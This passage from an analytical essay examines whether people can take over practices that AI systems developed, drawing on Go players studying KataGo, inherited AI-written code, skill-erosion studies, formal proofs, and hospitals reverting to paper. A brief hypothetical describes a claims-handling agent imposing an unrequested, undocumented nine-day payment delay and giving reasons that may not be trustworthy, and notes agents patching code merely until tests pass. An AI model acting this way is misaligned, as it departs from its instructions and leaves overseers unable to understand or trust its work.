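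Training several people also makes it more likely that at least one will learn the practice. If each learner has a 40 percent chance of mastering a procedure, a single apprentice will probably fail, but at least one of eight will succeed 98 percent of the time ($1-0.6^8$). Real groups do worse, because learners share the same difficulties and some pick a poor teacher. Still, an agency trying to take over a machine's practice would be unwise to train only one operator, however promising. Brinkmann and colleagues make a similar point about large populations, where skilled people can preserve a strategy until others have seen enough demonstrations to learn it.

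Their example of a discovery that people cannot learn is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It predicts them far better than people can, but it has not yet given scientists new intuitions, as AlphaGo did for Go players. Calling it unlearnable seems too strong. Scientists have little reason to learn to predict protein shapes by hand while the program is available, so the fact that no one can match it may partly reflect a lack of trying.

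### How Go players changed

Go players had a reason to learn what machines had discovered about their game. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and free programs stronger than any human followed in 2017. Professionals can study with these programs as much as they like but can't use them in a match, so they benefit in competition only if they can carry out what they learned without help.

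*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a free Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. By this measure, the quality of play was almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

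After 2016, players also tended to make their first novel move, one that produced a sequence never seen in the database, earlier in the game. Before AI, a novel move was worse than other moves by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance, and afterwards the difference shrank to about 0.1.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 opening moves by 1,241 Go professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the release of Leela, the first public program stronger than the best humans, the average move in the first 30 lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. After the release, this loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Players also chose the move the program ranked highest more often.

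Several comparisons suggest that the programs caused the improvement, although other things changed in those years and there was no controlled experiment. Players under about 27 improved more than older ones, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than the Japanese, who had taken less interest in AI. Crazy Stone, a weaker program released in 2015, had no visible effect, which suggests that players needed a stronger program to learn from and not just more practice.

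The gains were largest at the start of the game and shrank as Choi and colleagues included later moves. They suggest this is because the opening is the most uncertain part of the game. With few stones on the board, a player has the most options and is least able to work out where each will lead, so a program's evaluation is more useful.

### Understanding or memory

A less flattering explanation is that professionals memorised the program's openings and were on their own again once the memorised part ran out.

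Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement. When they removed the 40 percent of moves that matched the program's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence with no precedent. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. The researchers concluded that memorisation could not be the whole explanation.

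The blogger and competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, argues that these tests misunderstand how Go players memorise. Players learn local patterns, called *joseki*, mostly for the corners, and the corners barely affect one another early on, so a whole-board position can be new even when every corner is familiar. In one of the blogger's practice games, the position became unprecedented on move 7, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised as part of a local pattern. Programs also often rate ten or more early moves about equally, so a player who avoids a program's top choice may still be playing from memory.

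This is a strong objection to the tests based on new positions. The blogger also points out that the 2023 study examined only the first 60 moves, and that an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found no improvement after that point. Games usually last around 240 moves, and the important decisions mostly come after the first 60. On this view, players copied the program's patterns without understanding them well enough to play better later in the game.

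Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved more than older ones, by 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves and by 0.050 over the first 180. If the whole difference had come from the first 30 moves, the average over 180 would have been about 0.034. Later moves therefore seem to have contributed too, although all of that contribution could have come from moves 31 to 60.

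The measure also makes late improvement harder to see. As tuesdaybornwhale explains, a one-point mistake in an even game can lower the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, but hardly changes it once one side is far ahead. Many games are lopsided by the later stages, so players could be losing fewer points there without much effect on the measure. Even if players really didn't improve in the later stages, that wouldn't prove they had only memorised. A program's ideas may apply to the most games in the opening, while the middle of each game presents problems that nobody will meet again.

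Some players do seem to have learned principles. *go lives* (Lantz, 2026) interviews the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who said the main lesson of AI is that a player can abandon almost any standard pattern partway through if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. He said strong players still memorise, but what they memorise has shifted from exact sequences towards principles. He studies by forming a theory, predicting how KataGo will score a move, and working out why when he is wrong. KataGo is good for this because it estimates the lead in points, which is how people already judge a game, while earlier programs gave only a chance of winning.

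The same program can teach very little when people use it carelessly. Morse has seen weaker players treat it as an answer sheet and become overconfident about moves they can't explain. An acquaintance told the blogger tuesdaybornwhale that studying with AI had taken him to the highest rank on a Go server. The blogger looked at his games and concluded that he was consulting a program in every one. The acquaintance may have believed he was learning. An agency that let its trainee operators keep the AI system running "for reference" could also wrongly believe that they were learning.

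The evidence suggests that professionals adopted much of the machines' opening play, partly by memorising it and partly by learning when to depart from it. There is little sign so far that they adopted the judgement behind the machines' play in the rest of the game.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which means he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. Morse told Lantz that the handicap was worth about 18 points, and that FineArt, another strong program, wins around 90 percent of its casual games against professionals who get the same handicap.

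The other terms favoured him too. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse also believes that the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game after an odd early move by KataGo unsettled him. He played too cautiously, then overcompensated and started a fight he couldn't win. In the second game he steered into a corner sequence called the flying knife, which filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorised the correct answers from KataGo. Shin survived a dangerous fight later in the game and won by four and a half points.

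He won the third game by eleven and a half points, after losing about seven points of his original lead. He gave up some of those points deliberately, choosing slightly worse moves that kept the position simple so that he could avoid decisions he might get wrong.

Morse says he doesn't believe that a player who loses only seven points in a whole game could nearly hold his own without a handicap. Without a lead, Shin Jin-seo would have had no points to give up to keep the game simple, and would have had to enter the fights he was avoiding. The match shows that after years of study with such programs, the best human could beat one over a short match when he had a large head start and much more time. It doesn't show how far people have closed the gap since 2016, because nobody played a comparable match then.

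Morse's explanation of the remaining gap is more useful than the score for judging whether people could take over what KataGo does. He thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo did in this match. Shin had trouble deciding which position was better when two sequences led to quite different ones, each apparently winning by seven or eight points. KataGo makes that judgement much more accurately, by combining many signals in a way nobody can fully describe. This is one teacher's opinion about three games, but it fits the evidence that players improved most where they could reuse the program's answers.

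### Why a correct procedure can be impossible to follow

A person trying to carry out a written procedure can face at least four barriers: understanding, memory, speed and volume. They are worth separating because they have different remedies. This division is an inference from the evidence above and earlier examples, not an established scheme.

People don't always need to understand why a procedure works, as the cassava cooks showed, but they do need to know how to carry out each step. "Work out the likely sequences, then choose the one that leaves you in the best position" is a correct procedure for playing Go. Shin Jin-seo is superb at working out the sequences, but KataGo is stronger mostly because it is better at choosing among them, and the instruction doesn't help him choose. Similarly, "open gate four when the upper valley is nearly saturated" is no use to an operator if the system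 detects saturation from a faint pattern across nine hundred gauges. More text may not help, as the pilot studies found, but a new instrument that displays saturation might.

Memory is a barrier when a procedure is long and has to be exact. Morse says that Go professionals still make mistakes in the flying knife after years of study. Unlike Go players, operators can use a manual if they have time to find the right page. But a manual that covers every combination of events may be too big to use, like the branching chess instructions that became too large even for a language model.

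A person can also understand and remember a procedure perfectly and still be too slow to carry it out, as anyone using Google's data-centre formula by hand would be. Practice makes people faster, since experts come to recognise situations that beginners have to work out, but it won't help if, for example, a river rises faster than an expert can respond.

Sometimes the agency can instead give the operators more room for late or clumsy decisions by keeping the reservoirs lower in the storm season, though it would then have less water in summer. Shin Jin-seo's head start similarly gave him room for slightly inferior moves.

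Volume is the number of decisions, not the time allowed for each. Go provides no evidence about volume, because a player makes one move at a time. Suppose the river has 40 gates, each needs a decision every five minutes, and a trained operator takes two minutes to make one. That is 480 decisions an hour, and one operator can make 30, so the agency could keep up by hiring enough people to have 16 on duty at once. Hiring would not help if each gate had to respond within ten seconds, unless the operators could split a single decision into parts and work on them at the same time.

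Even then, sixteen people are no exact substitute for one system that monitors the whole river. If opening gate four changes how gate nine should be set, the operators have to keep telling one another what they are doing, and the procedure the engineers extracted may not cover how to do that. The agency would have to work out that part itself and practise it before the first real storm.

An ordinary computer program could also do the calculations while the operators supervise. They would no longer need to be fast, but somebody would need to understand the program well enough to notice when it was wrong and fix it.

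## Taking over software and proofs written by AI

Programmers have always inherited other people's code, and they now often inherit code that an AI system wrote. This is the closest existing parallel to the river agency's problem, but it is easier because the successors can read the code and run a copy without risking a flood. If people struggle to take over AI-written software, they will probably struggle more with procedures that nobody wrote down.

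### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, rather than the code. He called this understanding a theory, a word he borrowed from Ryle. Having a theory of an activity is more than holding a practice, because someone with a theory can explain the activity, justify it and answer questions about it as well as do it.

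Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can execute. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group, but it still proposed several major changes that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and described in its documentation. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

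He also described a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Customers' programmers, who had full documentation and guidance, regularly had problems that the first group solved easily.

On Naur's account, a programmer with the theory knows how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why that part is the way it is. She can also change the program to meet a new demand, because she sees how the demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought rules could not capture that sense of resemblance, any more than they can capture how people recognise a face.

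In Naur's terms, a program is therefore alive while a team that has its theory controls it. It dies when the team breaks up, though it may keep running and producing useful results for years. The death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur called reviving a program from its documents alone "strictly impossible". A new team would form its own theory, which might not match the code. He advised throwing the old code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program, and perhaps less.

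Two stories from experience are too little evidence for the word "impossible", and the recovery of Fogbank is evidence against it. The weaker claim that documents leave a good deal to rediscover is much safer, and it fits what Polanyi wrote about teaching.

Naur also wrote long before anyone could ask a machine to explain a program. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that agents can now read and modernise code that was once too risky to change because only the people who wrote it understood it. It adds that agents still have trouble with edge cases and the connections between systems because they lack context. Naur would probably have expected these problems. If an agent modernises a program, the people who own it may understand it no better than before.

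### When no programmer ever had the theory

Naur took it for granted that somebody once understood the program. But an agent might write a billing program over a weekend for an owner who checks only that the bills come out right. One could argue that this program was once alive in Naur's sense, because the agent could explain and revise its own work and so had the theory. Collins, who denies that machines have knowledge, would disagree. The practical position is much the same either way, because the agent may start its next session with only the code and some notes, rather like Naur's second group, and the supplier may withdraw the model altogether.

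Naur worried that a revived theory of a program would differ from the original programmers' theory. If no person ever had such a theory, human successors have one advantage, because they need only a theory that fits what the program does and lets them change it safely. They can check this by predicting the program's output on new inputs.

The disadvantage is that there may be no compact theory to find. Human programmers usually have to make sense of their code to finish it. An agent can keep patching a program until it passes its tests, and passing them may be the only justification for some of the patches. A successor who finds an odd line can't tell whether it is a mistake, a leftover or the fix for a rare case. AlphaEvolve's data-centre formula was short enough to work through, but ten thousand lines of that kind would be much harder.

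Naur's advice to start afresh is also riskier here. If the program contains an AI-originated practice, a new team may not rediscover it or notice that it is missing. The team would do better to keep the old program running while it writes the new one, then give both the same inputs and study every difference. This is easy with software, and each difference points to something the team has either improved or failed to understand.

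### How much of the code people still shape

AI now writes most new code at some large companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written…* reports that Google's share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later, and that the company announced a figure of 75 percent in April 2026. Snap reports at least 65 percent, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. For the first half of 2026, some teams at Meta aimed for 65 percent of their engineers to use AI to write more than three-quarters of the code they submit.

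These figures are weak evidence of how much of the code anyone understands. Google says that its engineers review what AI generates, but it has not explained how it calculates the percentage. Review can also range from working through a change line by line to glancing at it and seeing that the tests passed. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026), from Google Cloud, describes a team whose bottleneck moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. An organisation in a hurry could ease that bottleneck by reviewing less carefully.

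In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that humans remained involved. Decrypt's account that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which leaves roughly one in eight that did not.

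The 88 percent is hard to interpret because a person can steer an agent either by redesigning its solution or by telling it that it has misread the request, and the second doesn't give the person a theory of the program. The figure may also soon be out of date. By the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports.

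### Extending code that AI helped to write

The best evidence on handover comes from a randomised trial, *Echoes of AI* (Markus Borg, Dave Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Developers first added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, 39 of them with AI assistants and 37 without. The researchers then randomly assigned this code to 75 new developers, who had to add another feature without AI. Almost all the participants were professionals.

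The new developers took a median of 136 minutes if they had inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes if they had not. Times varied so much that this difference may well be due to chance ($p = 0.56$), and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code was nearly identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10 on a measure developed by CodeScene, the lead author's employer. In the first phase, AI assistance had cut the median time by about 31 percent. The first developers appear to have saved time without detectably slowing their successors, although the data are also compatible with a slowdown of about a fifth.

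All 75 successors were extending a stranger's code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. Most finished within five hours, although Naur would have expected both groups to struggle. People seem able to learn enough from a small program's text to make one modest change.

The trial provides much less evidence about the slow decay in Naur's compiler story. Of those who inherited AI-assisted code, 55 percent made an already complicated part of the program worse, compared with 31 percent of the others, which hints at such decay. But the first group also removed such complications more often (20 percent against 9), and a single round of changes can't show which tendency would be stronger over ten years.

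Only a third of the developers assigned to the second task submitted a valid solution. If difficult code drove some of the others away, the results don't reflect their difficulty. The times also leave out some of what a successor would have to learn. One participant who hadn't used Java for years spent 12 to 16 hours studying the tools before the researchers started counting.

The most serious limitation is that Borg and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Most of the AI users worked closely with their assistants, so a person usually had some theory of the result. One participant let an agent do most of the work and stepped in only to guide it. That person's code earned the highest quality score in the trial, but it added 3,094 lines, about 25 times as many as the median AI-assisted solution. The trial doesn't show what happens when a team maintains a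 large system that agents mostly wrote, and there seems to be no comparable trial of that yet. Borg and colleagues call for one, and suggest watching for "cognitive debt", which builds up as developers leave more of their thinking to the assistant.

### Learning while the AI does the work

An organisation planning a takeover might keep the AI system running and let its trainees use it. How much they learned would depend on how they used it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

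The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, probably because people working alone ran into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to it.

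Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
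| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Still, the pattern resembles what Morse reported about Go players who treat a program as an answer sheet.

Trainees may also rely on the system even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter of participants still did. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to get a clean comparison.

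Two later studies point the same way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and people requested more help when it was easier to get. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. The paper interprets this as a selection effect, in which contests that test people without AI screen out those who used it as a substitute for practice rather than an aid. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that talented people improve however they practise. An agency could take the inexpensive precaution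 of regularly testing trainees with the system switched off.

All these people were learning things that humans already knew how to teach. Trio, for example, has human authors and a manual. A trainee learning a practice that an AI developed has neither, and would presumably be more tempted to let the AI keep doing the work.

### What a checked proof gives its readers

In mathematics, by contrast, an AI system's output can be completely explicit. In a *formal proof*, every step is written in a language that a computer can check against fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Once they have, they can know that the result is true without understanding why.

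Knowing that a proof is correct, following it and being able to produce similar ones are separate achievements, and a small example shows the difference. For any whole number $n$ greater than 1, $n^4+4$ is never prime, because

$$n^4+4=(n^2+2n+2)(n^2-2n+2)$$

Anyone with school algebra can multiply out the right-hand side and confirm that the equation holds, without the least idea where it came from. A reader follows the proof in a fuller sense when she sees that adding $4n^2$ turns the left-hand side into a perfect square, and that subtracting it again leaves a difference of two squares:

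$$(n^2+2)^2-(2n)^2$$

If she has absorbed the method, she can use it on $n^4+64$. She adds and subtracts $16n^2$, a step she could not have learned from the first equation alone, and gets $(n^2+4n+8)(n^2-4n+8)$.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its AI model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an exception. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and a formal version had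 passed computer checkers. So people knew that the proof was correct almost from the day it appeared. It is also short enough for specialists to follow fairly soon. Only a few days have passed, so it is too early to say whether any of them can use the idea to build something new.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. Ten weeks later, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that this can happen without any outside force. Terence Tao described their proof on his blog.

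Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge were already working on the method and that OpenAI took it up after hearing about their work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Their own proof also relied heavily on AI. The sequence therefore doesn't show that people mastered the machine's method in ten weeks and then improved on it. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people learned from OpenAI's proof, or what they could have done without a machine.

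A proof also leaves out most of the work of finding it. The 10,000 agents must have tried many approaches that failed, and a mathematician who wanted to learn how to find such proofs might learn more from those failures than from the finished proof. The proof is a product of the agents' practice, which is whatever they did to find it. People can check, admire and use the proof without acquiring that practice.

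### An office with no code to read

Most fields have nothing like a proof checker. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Scientists can at least test such ideas with experiments. An ordinary office often has neither experiments nor code that sets out its procedures, so what follows is inference from the easier cases.

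Imagine the river agency also has a compensation office, where an agent has handled farmers' flood claims for several years. It holds certain claims for nine days before paying them. Nobody told it to, and its notes don't mention the delay. The delay may prevent overpayment by giving a second damage report time to arrive, or it may be left over from a computer fault that someone fixed long ago.

A programmer who found an unexplained delay in software could remove the delay from a copy and see what broke. The office could replay old claims through a copy of the agent, if it kept one, but that would show only what the agent would have done, not how farmers, insurers and inspectors would have reacted. To find that out, the office would have to stop the delay for real claimants and wait, perhaps for months. It could also ask the agent for its reason, but would then have to decide whether to believe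 the answer.

Another difference is that a theorem, once proved, stays proved, and people can rely on it even if they could never have found the proof. A compensation office keeps getting new claims, so its staff have to handle new cases, as the mathematician does when she moves on to $n^4+64$. Even with a complete archive of the agent's past decisions, all of them correct, they would still have to decide the next claim themselves.

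The staff have one advantage over a programmer who inherits a stranger's code. They may know the farms, the insurers and the law well, and Naur counted that kind of knowledge of the world as part of the theory. They could recognise the insurer's reporting deadline in the nine-day delay, where an outsider would see only a number. An office that kept people in touch with claimants while the agent did the processing would have a better chance of working out what the agent was doing.

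Naur's sign of a dead program suggests a test for the staff of such an office. Before the agency switches the agent off, it could give them a change in the law, such as a new rule for tenant farmers, and ask them to revise the procedure and explain which steps they left alone. Repeating the agent's steps on familiar claims isn't enough, because a dead program can do that too. If the staff keep the nine-day delay only because it has always been there, it is better to learn this while the agent is still running.

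## Going back to the older human method instead

The compensation office could also drop the nine-day delay and pay claims the way it did before it had an agent. Much of government would have this option, because clerks assessed taxes, paid benefits and issued licences long before AI. If their methods still work, it hardly matters whether anybody can learn the procedures an AI system developed later.

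Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 gives this view some support. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work on the code-sharing site GitHub, although they closed noticeably fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers even did better without ChatGPT, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). But ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, whereas the river agency would be going back after twelve years. Programmers had had little time to forget how to work without ChatGPT, and few companies could have reorganised around it.

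### What reversion needs

People can return to the old method only if it is on record, some of them can still carry it out, and the workload has not outgrown it. Connected systems must also be able to use its output, the law must allow slower or worse results, and the public must accept them. Any of these conditions can fail unnoticed while an AI system is running the function well.

Written instructions go out of date when people stop using them. The river agency's old manual may refer to gauges that the agency has since removed. A tax office would have a worse problem, because tax law changes constantly and staff have little reason to keep revising a method they have abandoned.

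Skill can fade even in people who go on doing related work. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites an observational study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI assistance, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. After they began using it, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in the examinations they did without AI. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the drop, and the study now carries a correction.

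Going back to the older method creates a workload problem if an organisation has cut staff or if demand has grown. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a breast-screening trial in which AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.3 percent with a similar rate of cancer detection. A clinic that reduced its staff to match would need about 80 percent more reading time to go back. Demand might also rise because the AI makes a service easier to use. If farmers can claim for a flooded field in two minutes, they will probably claim for small losses they used to absorb.

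The people or machines that receive the old method's outputs also have to accept them. A clerk can read another clerk's handwriting, but an insurer's agent may reject a scanned form, and a bank may take payment instructions only in the format that the compensation office's agent produces. The office could fix this only if these organisations cooperated, and they have no particular reason to act quickly.

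Finally, people may no longer accept the older method. A legislature that saw the agent decide claims within a day might have set a five-day legal limit, which the old office never came close to meeting. Families who built on land that used to flood won't tolerate floods like those of twelve years ago. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that a right to refuse automation means little if people who exercise it face delay, worse service or suspicion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about organisations, which may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but lack any workable alternative to it.

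### An accounting firm that switched off its software

The closest documented case of a planned return is a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which the researchers who studied it call AccComp. Its accountants used specialised software to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and to calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 the firm decided to drop the software and make its computer systems more uniform. The replacement didn't automate this work, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

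*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) reports that accountants at one firm had forgotten how to do the work without the software. Even experienced accountants struggled, and the firm had them relearn the work by doing it, which was laborious. Official rules gave little practical guidance on the figures. One accountant had checked the software's results only approximately, mostly trusting them to be correct, and wondered whether this was why problems later became hard to diagnose.

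In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) point out that such a loss can stay hidden for as long as the software runs. (The two papers disagree about how long that was. The earlier one puts it at more than a decade and the later one at seven years.)

AccComp was in a fairly easy position to return to the older method. An official at the national accountants' association thought every accountant should be able to do the job the software did. Some of the people who had used the software for years were still at the firm, and nobody had to work out what a machine had invented. The accountants regained at least some of the skill. One found it painstaking to check figures in a spreadsheet but said that doing so made the whole process clearer. The evidence comes from interviews, and only a handful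 of the people interviewed did this work, so it is stronger evidence that the skill had faded than of how much harm the loss did.

### Hospitals on paper

Cyberattacks give better measurements because they force hospitals to work by hand without warning. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured the effects on American hospitals using claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

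The exact size of that rise is uncertain. In a working-paper version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They estimated the rise at 21 or 36 percent, depending on which hospitals they used for comparison, or roughly one extra death per hundred such patients. They found no similar increase in deaths in the 30 days after discharge.

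Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat. The working paper found no rise in deaths at these nearby hospitals. However, a systematic review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cites a study of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were treated at hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent during the attack. That figure probably rests on few patients, but it suggests that an average across all patients can hide serious harm to those who need treatment within minutes.

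*When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, coped after an attack locked all its computers on 13 October 2021. Staff labelled blood samples by hand and carried them to the laboratory, which at first phoned back the results. They photographed scans with smartphones so that radiologists could assess them. Two midwives checked the handwritten tag on each newborn. The hospital had senior doctors or senior residents decide which tests and admissions could wait.

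| Weekly average | Same period in 2019 | Eight weeks after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 243 | 143 |
| Emergency room admissions | 2,480 | 2,084 |
| Outpatient imaging | 2,526 | 2,014 |
| Outpatient visits | 6,640 | 5,801 |
| Births | 86 | 79 |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 |
| Share of beds occupied | 83% | 64% |

Operations fell by 41 percent, while heart catheterisations, which are often urgent, held steady. Outpatient visits fell by 13 percent. Abbou and colleagues describe these as unaffected too, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The hospital protected urgent work by postponing elective procedures and referring complicated cases elsewhere, while ambulances took patients to other emergency rooms. The hospital had no laboratory system for about a week and no electronic records for about four weeks, and full recovery took eight.

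These attacks are an imperfect guide to losing an AI system. The hospitals lost their records and communications, but doctors were already making the medical decisions and could continue to do so. At the river agency, the AI system makes the decisions, so the people taking over would be out of practice at the central part of the job. However, an agency that gives up its AI system can keep its telephones, databases and spreadsheets.

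### An outage of days and a return lasting years

During an outage, people cope in ways that can't last. They work long hours, postpone what can wait and send cases to neighbouring offices. An office that handles 80 percent of its incoming claims for eight weeks builds up less than two weeks of unfinished work, which it can clear later. After a year at that rate, it is more than ten weeks behind and the backlog is still growing. Neighbouring offices may not be able to help if they have lost the same supplier. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, warns of this risk in finance, where many firms depend on a few AI providers and each firm sees only its own dependence.

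Unlike an attacked hospital, the river agency could plan its return. It could wait for the dry season, retrain its operators, and have them set the gates in a simulator while the AI system ran the real ones. It could also switch back one dam at a time. But advance notice alone isn't enough, as AccComp discovered, so the agency would have to check what its operators can still do before it sets a date.

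If the return lasts several years, people also have to do the old work as an ordinary job again. A retired operator might come back for a two-week emergency, but over years somebody has to train her successors, update the manual after each flood and explain to the press why the river is higher than it used to be. If too few people remember the work, the method has to be rebuilt, as with Fogbank. Nobody seems to have measured a return of this length from an AI system that had developed its own procedures.

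### Work that people never did

Some functions have no older method. Suppose the river agency's system also sends each of 6,000 farms its own flood forecast every ten minutes, a service the agency created only because AI made it possible. If the agency loses the system, it can redesign the service, close it, or try to have people take over the system's method.

People probably couldn't take over the service as it is because there are too many forecasts. Redesigning it looks more promising, since a few forecasters could issue a warning for each valley twice a day. Closing it is the simplest choice, but some farmers may have moved livestock to lower fields because they trusted the warnings, and they would be in more danger than if the service had never existed.

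Whether a function has a human predecessor can depend on how one describes it. Before AlphaFold, biologists could determine the shape of a single protein by experiment, but nobody could reliably predict the shapes of proteins in bulk. Going back to experiment is therefore possible for a laboratory that needs one shape, but not for a project that needs a million.

Some machines are impossible to operate by hand. Engineers make some fighter aircraft aerodynamically unstable so that they manoeuvre better, and a computer has to correct their flight many times a second. No pilot can react fast enough to do this, even though engineers designed the control program and can explain it. The usual safeguard is a backup computer. If engineers lost confidence in the whole control system, they would have to replace the system or ground the aircraft.

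Grounding aircraft is an option only because they can land first. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes that any equipment controlled by an AI agent should have a clearly marked manual control that lets anyone present start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. That would work well for a warehouse robot, but a river keeps flowing whatever happens to the system that runs its gates. The agency would therefore need to choose gate settings in advance that are reasonably safe in most weather, even if they waste water.

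### Making delegation reversible

Several recent proposals aim to let people go back, but "reversible" can mean either that people can undo a task's effects or that they can take over the whole function again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word in the first sense. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that an operation can be undone only if designers made it preserve whatever its reversal requires. Taking over a whole function also requires preparation, because people must keep the ability to do the work. The compensation office might be able to reverse every payment its agent makes and still have nobody who can decide a claim.

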